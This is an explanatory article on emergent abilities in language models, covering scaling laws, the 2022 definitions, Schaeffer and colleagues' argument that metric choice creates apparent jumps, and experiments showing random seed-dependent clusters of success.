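# Whether sudden gains in language model abilities can be predicted from smoothly changing measures

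## What a scaling curve shows and what is called an emergent ability

Language models are neural networks that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. Developers have improved them largely by making training runs bigger. As runs grow, a model's average prediction error falls gradually, along a curve that researchers can extend from small runs to large ones. But its score on a particular task, such as adding three-digit numbers, sometimes stays near the level of guessing while the training run grows by several factors of ten, and then climbs steeply. Since 2022 researchers have called abilities that appear this way *emergent*, and they have argued about whether the jumps are real and whether anyone could have predicted them.

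### Tokens, parameters, compute and loss

A language model handles text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In OpenAI's GPT-3, a token covers about 0.7 of a word on average, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it. A language model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's *parameters*, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts to give the actual next token a higher probability. The largest GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters.

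*Cross-entropy loss* measures how good the predictions are. For a text of $T$ tokens it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a tenth would have a loss of 2.30. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of about 10.8.

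*Scale* means the size of a training run, which researchers measure in parameters ($N$), tokens of training data ($D$) or *training compute* ($C$), the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Kaplan and colleagues estimate that each training token takes about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. This gives $C \approx 6ND$. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that a developer with a fixed compute budget therefore has to choose between more parameters and more data.

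What made scale so attractive to developers was how regularly loss responds to it. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, when a developer divides the compute well between model size and data, loss follows a power law:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $C_c$ is a constant fitted to the data. The exponent is small, so the loss falls slowly as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, and halving the loss takes $2^{20}$ times the compute, or roughly a million. But the trend held over more than seven *orders of magnitude* (factors of ten), an unusually wide range for an empirical rule.

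The formula cannot hold at every scale, because no model can predict text perfectly. Later versions therefore add a floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the form $L(C) = L_\infty + AC^{-\alpha}$, where $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains at any scale. On logarithmic axes, the loss above that floor falls near a straight line when plotted against $C$. The same text treats the law as a local empirical model rather than a theorem, because different experimental regimes give different slopes.

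### Drawing the curve for a single task

Loss is an average over all kinds of text. To see how one ability changes with scale, researchers give the same test to a family of models of different sizes, trained in much the same way, and plot the scores against training compute. This plot is a scaling curve. Each point requires a full training run, so there are usually few points. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) notes that results from five models spread over many orders of magnitude can look like a discontinuity even if the underlying curve is a smooth, fast-rising S.

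GPT-3's arithmetic is the standard early example of an emergent ability. Its developers wrote ten tests of 2,000 problems each, put the questions in plain English after a few worked examples, and gave credit only for the exact answer. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that on three-digit addition, every model below 6 billion parameters got under 1% correct, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Memorisation does not explain the jump, because a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems. On most of the word-unscrambling tasks in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, though, the same models' accuracy grew fairly smoothly with size.

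The horizontal axis of such a plot is nearly always logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in compute takes up the same width. A score exactly proportional to compute might be 0.1% at $10^{20}$ FLOP, 1% at $10^{21}$, 10% at $10^{22}$ and 100% at $10^{23}$. These scores would form a straight line on an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic one the curve stays at or below 10% for the first two thirds of the plot and then rises steeply.

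Something similar happens in the GPT-3 example. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP for the 13-billion-parameter model and $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ for the largest. Compute therefore grew by a factor of about 13 between the two models, while accuracy on three-digit addition grew slightly less, by a factor of 10. The axis doesn't fully explain the jump, though. If accuracy were also proportional to model size at smaller scales, the GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters would have scored about 1.7%, but it scored below 1%.

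Using a logarithmic axis is reasonable. Developers scale up by multiples, so they want to know what the next tenfold increase will achieve, and a linear axis would crowd all the small models together at the left edge. But the choice of axis is partly responsible for the "flat, then vertical" shape of the curve.

### The definitions of 2022

In February 2022 Ganguli and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, described the contrast between loss and single tasks as a general feature of large models. They argued that overall performance is predictable, because loss is predictable and tends to move with the average over many tasks, but that performance on a specific task can appear abruptly. They considered the two compatible because any one task is a tiny part of everything a model outputs and can change fast while the whole changes slowly. They compared this to weather, where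 a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Arithmetic was one of their three examples. In another, a family of Google models that write programs went from solving 6% of problems to 13% when the parameter count doubled, after a roughly hundredfold increase in parameters had brought very little improvement.

Wei and colleagues gave the phenomenon its usual name and definition a few months later. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they add that nobody could therefore have predicted it simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a scaling curve, performance stays near random up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above it. They collected dozens of cases from models of that period and noted that better training data might produce an ability at a smaller scale. The specific thresholds are now out of date, but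 most of the debate still refers to their definition.

Some researchers think "emergence" was the wrong word. According to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, emergence in complexity science requires a system to reorganise so that a shorter description in coarser variables is enough to predict its behaviour. For example, an engineer can describe flowing water by its mass and pressure without tracking the position of every molecule. Suddenness is neither necessary nor sufficient. A computer program that works only once its last control loop is in place goes from useless to correct in one step, but they would not call that emergence. They would reserve the word for cases where a network performs well by using new, compressed internal representations, and a jump in a test score does not show whether such representations exist.

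In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) takes the opposite view. He argues that abilities arise from the cooperation of huge numbers of simple nonlinear units, and that this is emergence in the same sense as in physics, chemistry or biology. Both positions concern what happens inside the network, and neither would help much in forecasting whether the next model will be able to add five-digit numbers. Most papers on language models use "emergence" to mean that kind of surprise. Krakauer and colleagues themselves cite a survey of around 100 papers, most of which equate emergence with a discontinuous appearance of abilities.

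### Steep and unforeseen are different things

The "therefore" in the 2022 definition joins two claims, but neither implies the other. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), which argues that the scoring rule creates many of the apparent jumps, calls them *sharpness* and *unpredictability*. A curve is sharp if the score changes a lot over a small range of scale. It is unpredictable if results at smaller scales don't show where, or how far, the score will rise. Some curves are only sharp, some are only unpredictable, some are both, and some are neither.

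Loss changes smoothly and predictably as training compute grows. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a power law with a floor to small training runs, which used up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4, and using it to forecast GPT-4's final loss on internal code. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and it was accurate.

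Steep curves can also be predictable. *Observational Scaling Laws* pools results from many existing models, rather than a few sizes from one family, and places each model on a few summary measures of general ability. With models spaced more closely along these measures, several of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent followed smooth S-shaped curves, and the scores of strong models could be predicted from curves fitted to weaker ones. GPT-4 was already public by then, so this shows that the weaker models' results contained enough information for a forecast, but not that anyone made one in time.

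Performance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, rose both steeply and unexpectedly with scale. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance in the one-shot setting (one worked example in the prompt). Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason, and proposed trying a different architecture at a similar size. Google then trained PaLM, which had the same general design and used about eight times as much compute, and it scored clearly above chance, so a new architecture had not been necessary. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) suggests that scale may not even determine when an ability appears. It treats emergence as both abrupt and random across initialisations, so two runs of the same size that differ only in their random starting weights can acquire an ability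 at different points or not at all.

Forecasts can also fail when performance changes gradually, though these cases get less attention. OpenAI sorted the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, then tried to predict GPT-4's success rate. The main error was on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted and scores had the least room to jump. Curves that change direction are a more serious problem. On Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, accuracy fell as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. That reversal was large, so it is not a pure example of gradual change, but extrapolation fails at a turning point even when the slopes on either side are shallow, because the earlier points trend in the wrong direction.

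### Three questions

For dangerous abilities, whether a gain can be predicted matters more than how sharp it is. Ganguli and colleagues chose harmless examples, but they warn that harmful abilities absent from small models may appear in large ones and be hard to anticipate. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a dangerous skill is far harder to contain when it arrives unexpectedly than when it develops predictably. If a developer knows that the next training run will probably bring some skill at, say, breaking into computer systems, it can prepare tests and safeguards first and so manage even a steep rise, whereas a slow rise may not be manageable if nobody thought to measure it.

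Three questions apply to any reported jump: whether the curve is steep, whether some other measure of the same ability changes smoothly, and whether anyone could have used that measure to predict the jump from the smaller models alone.

A smoother measure can exist without making a sudden gain predictable. Wei and colleagues had already found such a case. On six tasks where small models scored close to chance, they measured the models' cross-entropy loss on the correct answers. The loss improved steadily even where the scores were flat, but it did not enable them to predict the scale at which the scores would start to rise.

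The HumanEval forecast sets a higher standard, because OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished and used only information available before training began. Most of the predictions were close. To fit the curve, however, OpenAI needed problems that every small model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts, and it left out the 15 hardest problems. The method therefore can't cover problems that small models never solve, which are the ones where an emergent ability would appear.

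## How a scoring rule can make gradual improvement look sudden

Some tests give no credit for partly correct answers. If a ten-digit answer earns a point only when every digit is right, a model that goes from five correct digits to seven has improved a good deal, but its score has barely moved. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues turned this observation into a formula and checked it against published examples of emergence. They concluded that some of those examples were a "mirage" because the models had improved steadily and the jump came from the researchers' choice of metric, the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score.

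Wei and colleagues had considered this idea a year earlier and called it "at best an incomplete explanation", but the 2023 paper made it precise enough to test.

### From a smooth loss to a steep score

The argument starts from a scaling law. Suppose that a model's average loss per token on some task falls as a power law in its number of parameters $N$. To keep $L$ free for the length of the answer, write the loss as $\ell$:

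$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

Schaeffer and colleagues use this form only as an illustration. What matters to them is that the loss falls smoothly.

The second step undoes the logarithm in the loss, which gives the probability $p$ of the right token:

$$p = e^{-\ell}$$

The third step brings in the scoring rule. Under exact match, an answer of $L$ tokens scores 1 if all of them are right and 0 otherwise. If each token is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

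$$\text{exact match} \approx p^{L} = e^{-L\ell}$$

Schaeffer and colleagues prefer *token edit distance*, the fewest tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If we ignore additions and deletions, this distance is about $L(1-p)$. The table compares the two metrics for a ten-token answer.

| Probability of each right token | Loss per token | Token edit distance | Exact match |
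|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3.0 | 0.028 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.74 |

From the first row to the second, the model's errors fall from five to three, and exact match rises by less than three percentage points. From the second row to the third, errors fall from three to one, and exact match rises by 32 points. Edit distance improves by the same amount both times. The same product formula applies when the factors are skills or steps instead of tokens.

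In an interview about the work of Schaeffer and colleagues, Miranda said he found it fascinating that the curve bends even for a one-token answer, because $p$ is already an exponential function of the loss. He expected longer answers to make the jumps worse. Longer answers do leave more models with a score near zero, but they don't make the formula's curve any steeper on a logarithmic axis. Multiplying the loss by $L$ is the same as replacing the constant $c$ with $cL^{1/|\alpha|}$, which shifts the whole curve to the right without changing its shape. If the loss on a task halves whenever the model doubles in size ($\alpha = -1$), reaching a given score on a ten-token answer takes a model ten times as large as reaching it on a one-token answer.

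This helps explain why edit distance seems to change so gradually. Per-token accuracy follows the same curve as exact match but at smaller model sizes, possibly smaller than any the researchers tested. The smoothness therefore depends on the range of models plotted as well as on the metric.

### Multiple-choice questions

Exact match on long answers can't account for every reported jump, because several occurred on multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to pick an option. Wei and colleagues considered the scoring explanation incomplete for this reason. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice grading distorts the results in a different way. The score is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so a small change in probability can move it from 0 to 1.

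Suppose that larger and larger models give the correct answer to a two-option question a probability of 0.30, 0.40, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.60. Multiple-choice grading turns these into 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The Brier score for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the correct one. It goes from 0.49 to 0.36, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.16 (lower is better), changing by only 0.02 where the grade goes from 0 to 1.

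But a test has many questions. If they cross the halfway mark at different model sizes, the average grade rises gradually, even though the grade on each question flips at once. The average grade jumps only if many questions cross at about the same size. The step in the scoring rule makes this possible but doesn't explain why the questions would cross together.

### Small tests and missing model sizes

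Even under exact match, the formula never gives a score of exactly zero. The weakest model in the table gets one answer in a thousand right. But the lowest nonzero score on a 100-question test is 1%, and this model will get all 100 questions wrong about 90% of the time ($0.999^{100} \approx 0.905$). When that happens, it looks on a plot as if it can't do the task at all. A tester would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success.

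Schaeffer and colleagues call this a lack of *resolution*, and it affects exact match much more than edit distance. A test of 100 ten-token answers contains 1,000 tokens, and the weakest model gets about 500 of them right, so its per-token accuracy is easy to measure. GPT-3's developers used 2,000 problems for each arithmetic test, which gives fairly good resolution. Other tests were far smaller. Wei and colleagues mention that one of their emergent tasks, on logical arguments, had only 32 questions, so each question was worth about three percentage points.

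A shortage of large models also makes gradual improvement look more sudden. In March 2023, OpenAI offered public access to four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest has about 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so any improvement between those two sizes will look like a single leap.

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, accepts that the curve might be smooth if someone trained enough models to fill the gaps. But he says this wouldn't help much with prediction, because scores would still be flat below some size and rise above it, so extending the flat part would give the wrong answer. He contrasts GPT-4's loss, which OpenAI had forecast from far smaller runs, with other behaviours that he says are unpredictable even from models with half the compute. When he replotted one of the arithmetic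 examples on a linear axis, the jump between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there, though harder to read.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

In the first of the paper's three tests, Schaeffer and colleagues returned to GPT-3's arithmetic. They gave all four public models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems, with two worked examples in each prompt, and scored the same outputs in two ways. Exact-match accuracy jumped for answers of four or five digits, but scores based on token edit distance improved smoothly from model to model.

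Next they kept exact match but generated more test problems, so that they could measure lower accuracies. Every model then scored above chance on both tasks, including the models that had seemed unable to do them. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ predicts, and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

I think the second result is the more convincing of the two, because the scoring rule stayed the same.

 

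Small models' occasional successes are evidence about the models themselves, while a smoother curve under a new metric might reflect only the metric. Four models also provide few points for judging whether a curve is smooth. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, disputes that the abilities "evaporate" in these plots. Schaeffer and colleagues also had the largest model's outputs from the start and did not try to predict them from the other three models.

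### Counting jumps in BIG-Bench

The second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that jumps caused by the models should appear under every reasonable metric, while jumps caused by the scoring should appear mostly under a few strict ones.

To find candidates they used an *emergence score* from the original BIG-Bench paper. With $y_i$ as the score of the $i$-th model in order of size, it is

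$$\frac{\operatorname{sign}(\arg\max_i y_i - \arg\min_i y_i)\,(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

One measure of suddenness divides the total change in score across a model family by the typical change between neighbouring models. A family whose models score 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 gets a 4, because it improves in equal steps. A family whose models score 2, 3, 4, 5 and 60 gets a 58, because nearly all of the improvement comes in the last step.

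At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues then checked a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand. The cases on that list fell under only 4 metrics, and two of them, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because if most BIG-Bench tasks are graded by exact match or multiple choice, most jumps will appear under those two metrics even if scoring has no effect. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that many tasks have several metrics, so a jump could have appeared under the others. But several of the 39 metrics measure social bias, such as a gender stereotype score, and nobody would expect a new ability to appear there. The 2025 survey also describes the criteria for emergence as open to debate.

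Schaeffer and colleagues then used published outputs from Google's LaMDA models to compare metrics directly. They took the tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped under multiple-choice grading and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. Because this comparison changes only the metric and keeps the task and model fixed, it avoids the problem with the counts.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also raises the possibility that some jumps are due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and 10 model families, which gives about 90,000 combinations (the paper says about a million). With that many combinations, a few steep curves could appear by chance.

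### Creating jumps in vision models

For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create sudden abilities in vision models, where researchers had not reported any, by choosing harsher metrics.

Researchers trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on a standard set of photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a new score, the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, this score stayed low and then rose sharply with network size. In another experiment, transformers (the type of network behind most language models) classified handwritten characters, and accuracy improved gradually with size. When a model got credit only for classifying every character in a sequence correctly, the same improvement looked like a jump. A third experiment repeated this approach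 with handwritten digits and an older type of vision network.

Miranda compared this to an intervention, in which an experimenter changes one variable and observes the effect. It shows that a harsh metric is enough to create a jump, but it can't show that harsh metrics created the jumps in language models, because a similar curve can have a different cause.

### Errors are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false and that the error rate isn't the same for every token. They keep both assumptions because the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

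A single question doesn't need the independence assumption. When a model samples an answer token by token, its chance of getting the whole answer right is exactly the product of the probabilities it gives to each right token, given the right tokens before it. The approximation comes from replacing all those probabilities with one average, and it can be far off. Imagine three models that each get about nine tokens in ten right:

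- One gives every token a probability of 0.9. Its exact match is 0.35.
- Another gives nine tokens a probability of 0.99 and one hard token a probability of 0.1. Its exact match is 0.09.
- The last gets 90% of the questions entirely right and every token wrong on the rest. Its exact match is 0.90.

All three have an edit distance of about 1, so a forecaster can't predict exact match from edit distance alone. The second model is especially hard to forecast because its exact match score depends almost entirely on one token that hardly affects the average. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) avoids averaging by using the largest loss on any single token as a continuous counterpart to exact match, and still finds that models differing only in their seed fall into separate clusters.

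### What partial credit measures

Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* illustrates the case for partial credit with the sum 100 + 278. An answer of 376 seems much better than −9.34. Miranda makes a similar point about school exams, where a student who forgets to carry a one still gets some marks.

Wei doesn't find this persuasive. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and although 37 is closer than −2.591, he thinks partial credit is a poor measure of the ability to add and that any way of assigning it would be arbitrary. Edit distance, for example, can favour the answer that is further off. If the right answer is 500, it ranks 900, which has one wrong digit, above 499, which has three. A model can also earn partial credit without doing the whole sum, for example by working out the first digit from the leading digits of the two numbers. Some of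 the smooth improvement may therefore come from skills that are easier than addition.

Partial credit doesn't always remove a jump. Wei and colleagues rescored three emergent tasks with BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which compare an answer with a reference text and give credit for imperfect matches, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU and a version of ROUGE can themselves jump as answers gradually improve, though their simulations didn't cover BLEURT. BLEU multiplies together its scores for matching runs of one, two, three and four words, so an answer with no matching run of four words can score zero, even if it is a perfect three-word answer.

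This reply risks being circular. If every metric that shows a jump turns out on inspection to be sharp, no result could count against the theory. BLEU avoids this problem because its formula shows why it is sharp, without looking at any model's results, but a defender of the theory would need a similar argument for each new metric.

How much the smooth measure matters depends on how the model is used. For a user who needs the whole answer to be right, the model with $p = 0.7$ is almost useless and the one with $p = 0.97$ is often useful, even if the change between them is gradual. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, gave the more worrying example of a model that can design 90% of a pathogen, which might do no harm, while one that can design all of it could be deadly. The same commenter thought the paper was good news because it suggests looking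 for gradual measures that rise before the dangerous ability is complete. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and that they know of no study on whether human judgement has thresholds.

### Choosing the metric afterwards

Researchers chose accuracy and exact match before they knew how the scores would change with scale, but Schaeffer and colleagues chose edit distance after the jumps in arithmetic were well known. Another commenter in the LessWrong thread objected that anyone can find a transformation that smooths a known curve, but it is hard to know beforehand which one to use.

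One commenter in the thread replied that edit distance and the Brier score are natural choices that someone could have made without knowing about emergence. This is fair, particularly for the Brier score, which BIG-Bench already included. The commenter also predicted that progress on most benchmarks would continue to look gradual if researchers kept using these two metrics. Someone later asked what the metrics had correctly predicted in the two and a half years since, and no one in the thread gave an example. Later experiments found that switching to the Brier score does not by itself make task scores predictable.

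Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, raised a related objection in Quanta Magazine. She said the paper doesn't explain how to tell which metrics will show a sudden improvement, or when, so the abilities are still unpredictable. Wei similarly said that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if it could predict exact match, but that he hadn't seen substantial evidence of one doing so.

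### From explaining a jump to forecasting one

The same answers can produce a steep curve under one metric and a gradual curve under another, so a steep curve alone is not evidence that the model changed abruptly. But Schaeffer and colleagues write that nothing in their paper means language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some earlier claims appear to be mirages. They couldn't test several of the models because they were private, and they accept that some abilities might appear abruptly for other reasons.

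In a caption in their May 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that emergent abilities "are created by the researcher's choice of metrics", but they softened this to "can be explained by" in the final version. Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), where he said about artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The experiments don't support this prediction, because none of them predicted a result that was still unknown.

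The formula also can't turn a steadily falling loss into a score that gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply, because exact match rises whenever $p$ does. Wei cites curves of this shape as some of the best evidence for emergence.

Even where the formula fits, it has to use the right loss. Slides from a 2026 Stanford reading group on Schaeffer and colleagues note that the whole argument requires an underlying scaling law, and GPT-3's results on three-digit sums show how much the predicted accuracy depends on which law is used. Exact-match accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion, which correspond to total losses over the answer of 2.53 ($-\ln 0.08$) and 0.22. The loss on these answers therefore fell by a factor of 11 while the model grew by a factor of 13. The loss on text in general falls much more slowly, with an exponent of about 0.076 for the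 number of parameters according to Kaplan and colleagues. If the loss on the sums had fallen at that rate, accuracy would have risen from 8% to only about 13%.

A forecaster could instead have fitted the formula to results on the sums themselves, using the models with 2.7 and 13 billion parameters. The smaller one scored below 1%. If its true success rate was 1%, the formula predicts 39% for the largest model. A true rate of 0.1% gives 62%, and 0.01% gives 74%. All three forecasts show a large jump, which counts in favour of the formula, but they differ widely because a score "below 1%" could mean any of these rates. They also rely on the 13-billion-parameter model, which had already begun to succeed. Without it, the forecaster would have had to measure success rates so small that a model might get none of 2,000 problems right. Some later forecasting methods therefore sample many answers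 to each problem.

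## Jumps that remain when the score is continuous

Schaeffer and colleagues assume that loss falls smoothly as models grow, and use a formula to explain how exact match can still jump. The formula doesn't cover tasks where the loss itself jumps.

A score can jump from one model size to the next even when the metric is continuous. A continuous metric changes by small amounts when a model's probabilities change by small amounts, but the probabilities may change a lot between sizes. Suppose one model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the next larger model assigns it 0.95. Squared error and log loss have no threshold, but the squared error falls from 0.96 to 0.0025 and the log loss from 3.9 to 0.05.

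The probabilities need not change gradually with scale, because models of different sizes come from separate training runs with separate random starting weights. Researchers often use the same seed across sizes, but as Zhao, Qin and colleagues point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, the starting weights it produces for different sizes are not meaningfully related.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, give an example of a jump under a continuous metric. While training a 13-billion-parameter model from scratch, they repeatedly tested it on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 four-option questions. At around 800 billion training tokens, its accuracy and the probability it gave to the correct option both rose suddenly. The jump occurred during a single training run, so it doesn't show what happens as models get larger.

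The same experiments suggest that the models had learned to answer by choosing a letter. The standard format requires the model to pick a letter from A to D. The alternative *cloze* format removes the letters, and researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to the answer texts. After 210 billion tokens of training, ten 7-billion-parameter models averaged 25.9% in the standard format, where guessing gives 25%, but 37.5% in the cloze format. They could already use some of the relevant knowledge, but not yet by choosing a letter. The cloze scores gave an early signal, but finding it required changing the question format as well as the metric.

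### Hundreds of training runs at the same size

A scaling curve usually has one training run at each size, so it can't separate the effect of size from luck. Zhao and colleagues separated them by training small transformers from scratch, with 250 seeds per size on a counting task and 200 on addition.

In the counting task, the prompt gives two numbers and the model must write out the whole sequence from one to the other. Models trained on sequences of length up to 30 and were tested at length 60. For addition, they trained on lengths up to 35 and were tested at length 40. They wrote each sum backwards, with extra markers to help line up the digits. Both tests therefore measured whether a model had learned a procedure that works on problems longer than those it trained on.

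At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one of runs that mostly succeeded and one of runs that mostly failed. Because the clusters appear among models of the same size, neither a logarithmic axis nor a gap between model sizes can explain them.

The scoring rule might still have created them, since the first results used exact match. To check, Zhao and colleagues used the largest loss on any single token, averaged over the test problems $X$:

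$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\max_i\, \ell_i(x)$$

Here $\ell_i(x)$ is the loss on the $i$-th token, given the correct tokens before it. If the highest loss is below 0.69, every correct token has a probability above one half, so a model that always writes its most likely token will get the whole answer right. But the measure itself has no cutoff, and it can't change faster than the fastest-changing token loss.

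The addition models still formed clusters under this measure. In the counting task, the failing runs were more spread out, but they still formed a visible bump at the model sizes with the clearest split. The choice of metric affects how far apart the clusters look, but thresholding can't explain the gap between them.

### How the usual result can jump while the average rises slowly

When the scores of different runs fall into two clusters, a gradual change in the chance of success can look like a sudden jump. For example, failed runs might score 0% and successful runs 90% at each of five model sizes, with only the chance of success changing with size.

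| Model size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 3 | 45% | 40.5% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 5 | 80% | 72% | 90% |

The most common score, or *mode*, rises from 0% to 90% between the third and fourth sizes, although the chance of success rises by only 15 points. A researcher who trains one model per size would see a single clean jump about 47% of the time, and it could come at any of the four steps. About half the time, the curve would rise and later fall.

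In the real experiments, successful runs also improved as models grew, so scores could rise steadily for a seed whose runs all fell in the same cluster. Scores jumped when a seed's runs switched clusters. Zhao and colleagues found both patterns in the counting task among models trained on the same data with the same settings.

For addition, a run counted as successful if its accuracy was above 20%. The share of successful runs and their average accuracy both rose gradually, even where the mode jumped, except in the step from two layers to three. The smallest models never succeeded on the longer sums, and highly successful runs appeared abruptly once the network had three layers or two attention heads. Similarly, in counting, one-layer models were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but all of them failed at length 60, however wide the network.

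Zhao and colleagues interpret this limit as the minimum capacity for the task. It is smaller than the size at which most runs succeed, so a single run per size can easily give the wrong impression of how large a model must be for an ability to be possible. But a minimum capacity also means that the chance of success can itself jump where it first rises above zero.

The chance of success can also fall as models grow. When the counting models got wider at a fixed depth, their average accuracy dropped and then recovered. It dropped because fewer runs succeeded, while performance kept improving among the runs with at least 50% accuracy. This could explain at least one U-shaped curve, a shape that Wei considers strong evidence of emergence and that the formula of Schaeffer and colleagues can't produce. A forecaster who had measured the chance of success perfectly at the smaller widths would therefore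 have extrapolated in the wrong direction.

Clusters are easier to understand when two rules fit the training data. In another of these experiments, models learned to turn statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?". A model that always moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?". The question examples in training fitted both rules, but the test used sentences for which the rules produce different questions.

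Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Six-layer models were more consistent. Most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had settled on the wrong rule. When the researchers varied the training sentences instead of the model size, even the average over 80 seeds jumped from near 0% to about 80%, so averaging over seeds doesn't always give a smooth curve.

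### Multiple choice after a partial restart

Training hundreds of large language models would be far too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an existing model with half a billion parameters, and replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random ones. They made 80 such copies and trained each further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions.

With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most copies scored close to 0%. With 10%, they split into a cluster near 0% and another at or above 25%. With more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around or above 25%. A model that guesses letters at random scores about 25%, so a model that scores near 0% isn't producing valid answers. Most of the jump therefore came from learning to respond in the required format, as it may have in the run that Madaan and colleagues followed.

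The split also appeared when the copies were scored by negative log likelihood instead of accuracy. At the 10% mixture, these scores formed more than one cluster, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution ($p < 0.001$). At 5%, log likelihood showed clusters that were not visible in accuracy, because nearly every copy had an accuracy of zero. The training loss, by contrast, had a single smooth peak across the 80 runs, so the two groups could not be seen from it alone.

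This is weaker evidence about scale than the experiments on small transformers. The original model could already answer MMLU questions, so the copies were relearning an ability with most of their old weights in place. Copies of a model three times as large consistently scored around or above 25% with the 10% mixture, but they trained for five passes through the data instead of two, so size may not be the only reason they did better.

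### Jumps during training

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues studied when an ability appears during training. They used Pythia, a public family of language models with copies, or *checkpoints*, saved throughout training. They tested five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each.

One test used a single prompt containing the numbers 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, where the correct next token is 9. The probability of that token stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Some of the smaller models never made this jump, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models also made it earlier on average, although the timing varied between seeds.

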